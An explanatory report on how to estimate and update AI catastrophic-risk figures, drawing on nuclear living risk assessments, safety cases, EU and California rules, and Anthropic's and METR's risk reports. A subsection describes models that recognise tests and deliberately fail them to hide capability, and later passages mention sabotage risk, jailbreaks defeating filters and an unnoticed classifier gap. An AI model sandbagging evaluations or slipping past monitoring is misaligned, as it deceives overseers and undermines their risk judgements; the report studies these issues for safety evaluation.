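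The observed figures were close to the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that numbers in Anthropic's private August risk report implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the strongest internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this doesn't settle the question because the policy distinguishes productivity from the rate of progress.

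Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't stated which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on the speed of progress and the company's position under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

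This crossing mainly affects the weights in a risk estimate. Faster research doesn't by itself make a model of a given capability more dangerous, so the entries in the table can stay the same, but the higher rows become more likely at earlier dates. In the Markov model with random releases, the expected cumulative hazard for the first year was 0.0183. If there were six releases a year on average instead of three, it would be 0.0278, about 50% higher, with no change in the hazard rate of any release.

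### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. The illustrative table supports this objection, since the rate within a single row varies by a factor of four with the number of attempts and the quality of the filter. A developer that looks only at capability also can't tell whether the safeguards required at a threshold are sufficient.

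A regulator could limit the risk directly. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But risk estimates are much less reliable for AI than for aircraft, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives as the main argument against risk limits. A limit would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates.

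Another approach is to set the capability threshold from a risk limit. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.01 major-harm events a year. With 20 attempts a year and a filter that misses 5%, 0.2 attempts a year get past both safeguards, so no more than 5% of those may cause major harm. The threshold is therefore release 2's level of capability. If the filter's miss rate rose to 10%, the limit would fall to 2.5% and release 2 would exceed it. The developer can test against the threshold without recalculating the risk each time, as long as the deployment and safeguards stay the same.

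A developer could still bias the estimates used here, but outsiders can at least see which numbers the threshold depends on and challenge a particular one, such as the filter's miss rate.

### Models between two levels

Because capability increases gradually, a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. In the running example, a model halfway between the levels of releases 2 and 3 has no row, and using the row for the lower level could greatly understate its risk.

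SaferAI's method allows for this by interpolating between the levels that experts have assessed. The result depends on the curve, so halfway between levels with shares of 5% and 20%, a straight line gives 12.5%, while constant percentage growth gives 10%. With 20 attempts and the better filter, the hazard rate would be 0.025 or 0.02 a year, compared with 0.01 in the row for release 2, so interpolating changes the estimate more here than the choice of curve does.

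A smooth curve can also be wrong if risk jumps at some capability level. The simulated experts in the cyber study often described narrow bottlenecks, such as a difficult exploit, beyond which an attacker could do much more. A sharp threshold close to such a bottleneck may describe the risk better, so analysts should ask experts about more tasks near any suspected jump.

A developer can still use a sharp threshold to decide when to add a safeguard. It has to decide at some point, even if the danger rises smoothly, and a clear rule is easier for outsiders to check. But it would be a mistake to treat every model below the threshold as equally safe.

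### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, its score stops rising even if its capability keeps growing. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. At the current pace of progress, such benchmarks may not stay suitable for long.

A model with a perfect score belongs in the top row of a conditional table, or above it. The analyst can treat that row's rate as a lower limit, or add harder tests and new rows. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on welcomed the move towards more open-ended tests, including the UK institute's simulated networks.

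If the test changes, analysts have to ask the experts again, because their answers referred to specific tasks. This can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario, and many new models could appear before the analysts have covered all nine scenarios. Simulated experts are faster, but an analyst who uses them should at least repeat the calculation with the human experts' higher figures.

### Models that recognise a test

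A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities as well as its bad behaviour, and so appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

The calculation for an uncertain crossing can include this possibility. Suppose a model above the threshold recognises half of the tests and deliberately fails those. The test then detects 40% of crossings instead of 80%. If the initial chance of a crossing is again 20%, a negative result lowers the expected rate only from 0.0088 to 0.0066. Evaluators unaware of the problem would report 0.0031, less than half of the correct figure.

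Evaluators rarely know how often a model conceals its ability, so the 40% would itself be a guess. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again. A different type of evidence could be more useful, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), which Anthropic plans to include in its assessments. Suppose an interpretability check detected half of all crossings, had a 10% false alarm rate, and made its errors independently of the behavioural test. If both were negative, the expected rate would be 0.0043.

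## When should a risk estimate be updated?

A conditional estimate stays correct only while its conditions hold, so somebody has to keep checking which entry in the table applies. Each check takes work, and how often it is worth checking depends mainly on how fast the hazard rate is rising.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose that the hazard rate is λ₀ on the day of the estimate and then grows exponentially at rate g, so that it is λ₀e^(gt) after a time t. The analyst keeps the estimate for a time D. The cumulative hazard over that time is the integral of λ₀e^(gt) from 0 to D, or λ₀(e^(gD) − 1)/g. Dividing this by D gives the true average rate, and dividing again by λ₀ compares it with the estimate:

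true average ÷ estimate = (e^(gD) − 1)/(gD).

If the hazard rate doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, so g is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08 a year.

| Age of the estimate (illustrative, doubling every four months) | True average since the estimate ÷ estimate | True rate on the last day ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 3 months | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| 6 months | 1.76 | 2.83 |
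| 12 months | 3.37 | 8 |

For short delays, the average error is close to gD/2, so halving the delay roughly halves the error. For longer delays, the error grows more than proportionally with the delay.

The four-month doubling time for the hazard rate is an assumption. Published doubling times, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 4.7 months for cyber tasks, are for the length of task that a model can complete, and nobody knows how hazard depends on task length. If task length doubled every four months and hazard rose with its square root, hazard would double every eight months, and the factor after a year would be 1.76. If hazard rose with the square of task length, it would double every two months, and the factor would be 15.1.

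An analyst who thinks those two cases equally likely should expect an average factor of 8.5 after a year, far above the 3.37 for a four-month doubling, because the fast case raises the average much more than the slow case lowers it. With monthly updates, the factors would be 1.20 in the fast case and 1.04 in the slow case. Frequent updating therefore also lets the analyst work with a less precise estimate of the growth rate.

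### How large should the safety margin be?

A developer can allow for growth by acting before the estimate reaches the limit. Suppose that it makes a new estimate at intervals of D and then needs a further time R to put new safeguards in place. If one estimate falls just short of the level that prompts action, the hazard rate can keep growing for D + R before better safeguards take effect. To keep the rate below a limit L throughout, the developer has to act whenever an estimate exceeds

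L × e^(−g(D + R)).

A developer might set a limit of 0.01 cases of major harm a year, make a new estimate every three months, and need two months to install a safeguard. At the assumed growth rate, the hazard grows 2.38-fold over the combined five months, so the developer has to act when it reaches 0.0042 a year. Release 2, at 0.005 a year, is only halfway to the limit but already above this level. If the developer waited for the next estimate before acting, the hazard would reach the limit after four months, one month before the new safeguard was in place.

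Shortening R or D by a month reduces the margin by the same amount, so a developer may gain as much by keeping a stronger filter tested and ready as by running its evaluations more often. The margin can also be smaller if the limit applies to the average rate, in which case the first formula gives 1.59 for the same five months.

A risk estimate starts to become outdated when evaluators collect their evidence, not when they publish it. For example, METR's November 2026 review assessed Anthropic's models as they were 16 weeks earlier. In that time, a hazard rate that doubled every four months would have risen by 90%.

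All of this assumes smooth growth. In the running example, the rate jumps eightfold on the day release 3 replaces release 2, and a margin of 2.38 wouldn't cover that. When the developer makes the change itself, the only safe time to make a new estimate is beforehand.

### Living risk assessments and risk monitors

Nuclear plants change too, though more slowly. Their operators replace parts, rewrite procedures and learn from accidents elsewhere. In *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to keep a plant's fault trees and related models up to date. Analysts revise a living assessment as necessary to match the current plant. They also record the plant information or assumption behind every part of the model, so that when something changes, they can find the numbers that depend on it.

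The analysts sort each change into one of three groups. If it doesn't affect the model, they only record it. If it has a small effect, they hold it for the next scheduled update. If it has a large effect, they schedule an update straight away. They log the small changes because several of them together may justify an update that none would justify alone.

The IAEA advises operators not to let unassessed changes accumulate for more than a year, and to audit the process and formally amend the model every three years even if nothing major has happened. It considers continuous updating impractical because analysts have limited resources and must control both the changes and the documents. An operator that does most of the work itself might need four to seven experts.

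A risk monitor is a separate tool that recalculates a plant's risk based on which equipment is working at that moment. If staff take a pump out of service for repair, the monitor treats it as unavailable instead of giving it its usual small chance of failure. Staff may update the equipment's status daily, but the underlying model changes only when the living assessment does. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005), the first risk monitors began operating in 1988, and more than 110 were in use by the end of 2003.

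Before carrying out maintenance, a US nuclear plant operator must make a fresh assessment of risk and manage any increase, according to a rule quoted in *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). With the NRC's approval, some plants also use their risk models to calculate how long a piece of equipment may stay out of service.

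The rules set maximum intervals for updating the models themselves. In the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* covers plants that choose to relax some requirements on equipment that has little effect on safety. These plants must review changes and update the model as appropriate at least once every two refuelling outages, usually every three to four years. *Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires plants with a combined licence for construction and operation to upgrade their models every four years. *Analysis requirements*, from a separate set of licensing rules, allows up to five years between routine updates.

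A required update interval doesn't guarantee that the risk model matches the plant. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September, reports that once the agency had approved a plant's use of its risk model, no later inspection checked that the model still matched the plant. NRC staff visited eight facilities to see how operators handled model updates. Inspectors now have guidance on reading the operator's log of changes, looking for a backlog and comparing past modifications with the model.

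### What carries over to AI

Developers could easily copy the calculation of how long equipment may stay out of service. Suppose a developer accepts an extra cumulative hazard of 0.001 each time monitoring goes down. With release 1, losing monitoring raises the rate of major harm from 0.001 to 0.005 a year, so the developer could take three months to repair it. With release 3, the rate rises from 0.04 to 0.2 and the same allowance runs out in 2.3 days, so a repair deadline set for release 1 would be far too long.

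The NRC's inspectors make two further checks that suit AI safeguards. First, they check that the operator adds up the risk from such outages over 52 weeks, since outages that are each acceptable can together pose an unacceptable risk. Ten outages of 2.3 days each would add 0.01 to release 3's hazard for the year, a quarter of its normal level. Second, they check that if the operator can't be confident after an unexpected failure that the backup is free of the same fault, it allows for that in the calculation or takes extra precautions. Similarly, if a new jailbreak has just got past a developer's filter, the developer shouldn't assume that monitoring still works.

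A risk monitor depends on correct information about what is broken. Reactor staff usually know that a pump is out of service because they took it out, but an AI safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about that report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A risk monitor that listed the classifier as working would have been wrong for those eleven months. Sending harmless test requests through each safeguard every day would be an easy way to shorten such gaps.

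The nuclear intervals don't carry over at all. In four years, a hazard rate that doubled every four months would grow 4,096-fold.

The US rules also distinguish maintaining a risk model, such as by entering new plant data, from upgrading it, such as by adopting a new method or widening its scope. Inspectors check that other experts have reviewed each upgrade. An AI developer could likewise replace the 1% in release 1's tree with release 2's 5% within days, and reserve the slower outside review for changes to the tree's structure, such as a new branch for harm that no user asked for.

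### Calendar dates or update triggers?

The simplest rule for AI is to update risk estimates at shorter regular intervals. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report needed an extra update nine months after its first edition. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half of the time grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. An annual report published in January would have left readers with the lower figure for the rest of the year.

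A simple calculation shows how the best interval depends on growth. Suppose that each update costs c, and that an estimate which is 100% too low costs v a year in bad decisions. With an average error of about gD/2, the yearly cost is

c/D + vgD/2,

which is lowest when D = √(2c/(vg)). If growth becomes four times as fast, the interval should halve. Cheaper updates also justify shorter intervals, so automating evaluations can improve safety even if the results are no more accurate.

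AI risk doesn't rise smoothly, so updating a risk model only on fixed dates can leave it out of date when conditions change fast and waste work when they don't. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on didn't agree on how often to update a model, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that fixed dates alone aren't enough. Four events could serve as triggers, each affecting different parts of the fault tree.

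| Update trigger | What the analyst would revise first |
|---|---|
| Release of a significantly more capable model | The chance that an unblocked attempt causes major harm |
| Evidence of a new type of attack campaign | The frequency of attempts, and whether safeguards fail together |
| Results of a new capability evaluation | The capability level, and so the row of the conditional table |
| Failure of a core assumption | Every number that depends on it, and possibly the gates |

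The running example shows the advantage of triggers. Releases 2 and 3 arrive after four and eight months, and the true cumulative hazard for the year is 0.0153. The last column below adds up the rates the developer would have believed at the time.

| Illustrative rule | Estimates in the year | Cumulative hazard according to those estimates |
|---|---|---|
| January only | 1 | 0.0010 |
| January and July | 2 | 0.0030 |
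| Every three months | 4 | 0.0118 |
| In January, then a month after each release | 3 | 0.0121 |
| In January, then on the day of each release | 3 | 0.0153 |

Updating the estimate twice a year captures only a fifth of the hazard, because the July estimate still describes release 2 when release 3 comes out. Three estimates tied to releases capture slightly more of the hazard than four on fixed dates, even when the second and third release-based estimates are a month late.

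If the trigger for an update is a "significantly" more capable model, somebody has to decide whether a new model qualifies, and a developer has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. A more objective trigger would be success on a task that marks the next row of the conditional table. Triggers can also miss slow changes. Ten changes that each raise the hazard rate by 7% would nearly double it, though none might seem worth an update. A fault like the classifier gap doesn't set off a trigger until somebody finds it.

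The best rule therefore probably combines immediate updates for large changes, a log for small ones, and a maximum age for the estimate, as in nuclear practice. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts should record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so they can tell which assumptions a new incident or threat report calls into question. This requires information such as usage logs, much of which only the developer has.

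### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In most industries, a developer completes it before the system goes into service and seldom revises it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for research on when and how AI developers should update theirs after deployment.

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a method later that year in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They borrowed it from automated driving, where engineers link the claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim may no longer hold. Software can then help the developer find and revise the parts of the argument that depend on that claim. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case template for offensive cyber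 capabilities.

In the running example, one claim is that release 1 faces five serious misuse attempts a year. The indicator could be the number of attempts the developer detects in a quarter, with a threshold of five. If the claim is true and the developer detects every attempt, the count reaches five in only 0.9% of quarters. If attempts have risen to 20 a year, the count reaches five in 56% of quarters, and the chance of this happening at least once in two quarters is 81%. A threshold of four would catch the rise within one quarter 73% of the time, but would give a false alarm in 3.8% of quarters.

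The claim that 1% of unblocked attempts cause major harm is harder to monitor, because release 1 has only one unblocked attempt every ten years. The developer would have to use an evaluation score as the indicator, and would again face the problem of turning scores into probabilities.

An indicator also can't warn about a danger that the safety case leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating its research was low. METR thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. An indicator that tracked only full automation would have given no warning while research sped up. Outside reviewers are more likely to find such a gap than software that checks existing claims.

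### Legal duties

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both triggers and a maximum age to determine when a company must update its risk report on a model. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. These grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that earlier evaluations are less valid than they seemed. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market.

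For its most capable models, the company also has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. Signatories describe in advance the conditions under which their justification would fail, in effect writing their own list of update triggers.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in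 imminent danger, but these deadlines don't cover recalculating the risk.

At the assumed growth rate, the true average hazard would be less than twice an estimate kept for the Code's six months, so these deadlines suit AI much better than the nuclear ones. But the EU and California both largely leave the method of assessment undefined, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so a company could meet every deadline with poor estimates.

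### What AI companies do

Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly a careful assessment can go out of date. In a 2025 pilot, the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Extending the conclusion this way saves work, as long as someone honestly checks whether each new model falls within the scope.

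The February 2026 report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had already developed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR released two versions of the review, one for the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for expected corrections. It said it would publish another if the final text changed METR's opinion.

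Anthropic published its next report in August, a 186-page document covering February to July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had at first been sceptical of these periodic reports, found that the company disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it could have withheld. According to rud.is, the rating for the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, partly because models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests.

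Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

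This error was already present on the day of publication, so more frequent reports wouldn't have fixed it. An initial error also multiplies with the error that grows as the estimate ages. If an estimate starts out too low by a factor of 1.5 and the developer keeps it for six months, the true average risk over that period is 2.6 times the estimate.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. A risk estimate updated only after public releases would have missed all three, even though staff were already using a model more capable than any the public had. According to thezvi, including the recent internal models raised the estimated pace of improvement in Anthropic's models from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

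OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews produce a new estimate before each change that the company controls. They don't cover changes between reviews, such as a new jailbreak or a rise in misuse attempts, so the company would still need to define which events trigger an update and set a maximum age for each estimate.

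Outside reviews could also be faster. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, long enough for a hazard rate that doubled every four months to grow by 55%. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. Evaluators who already have access when a new model finishes training wouldn't have to spend the first weeks of each review getting access.
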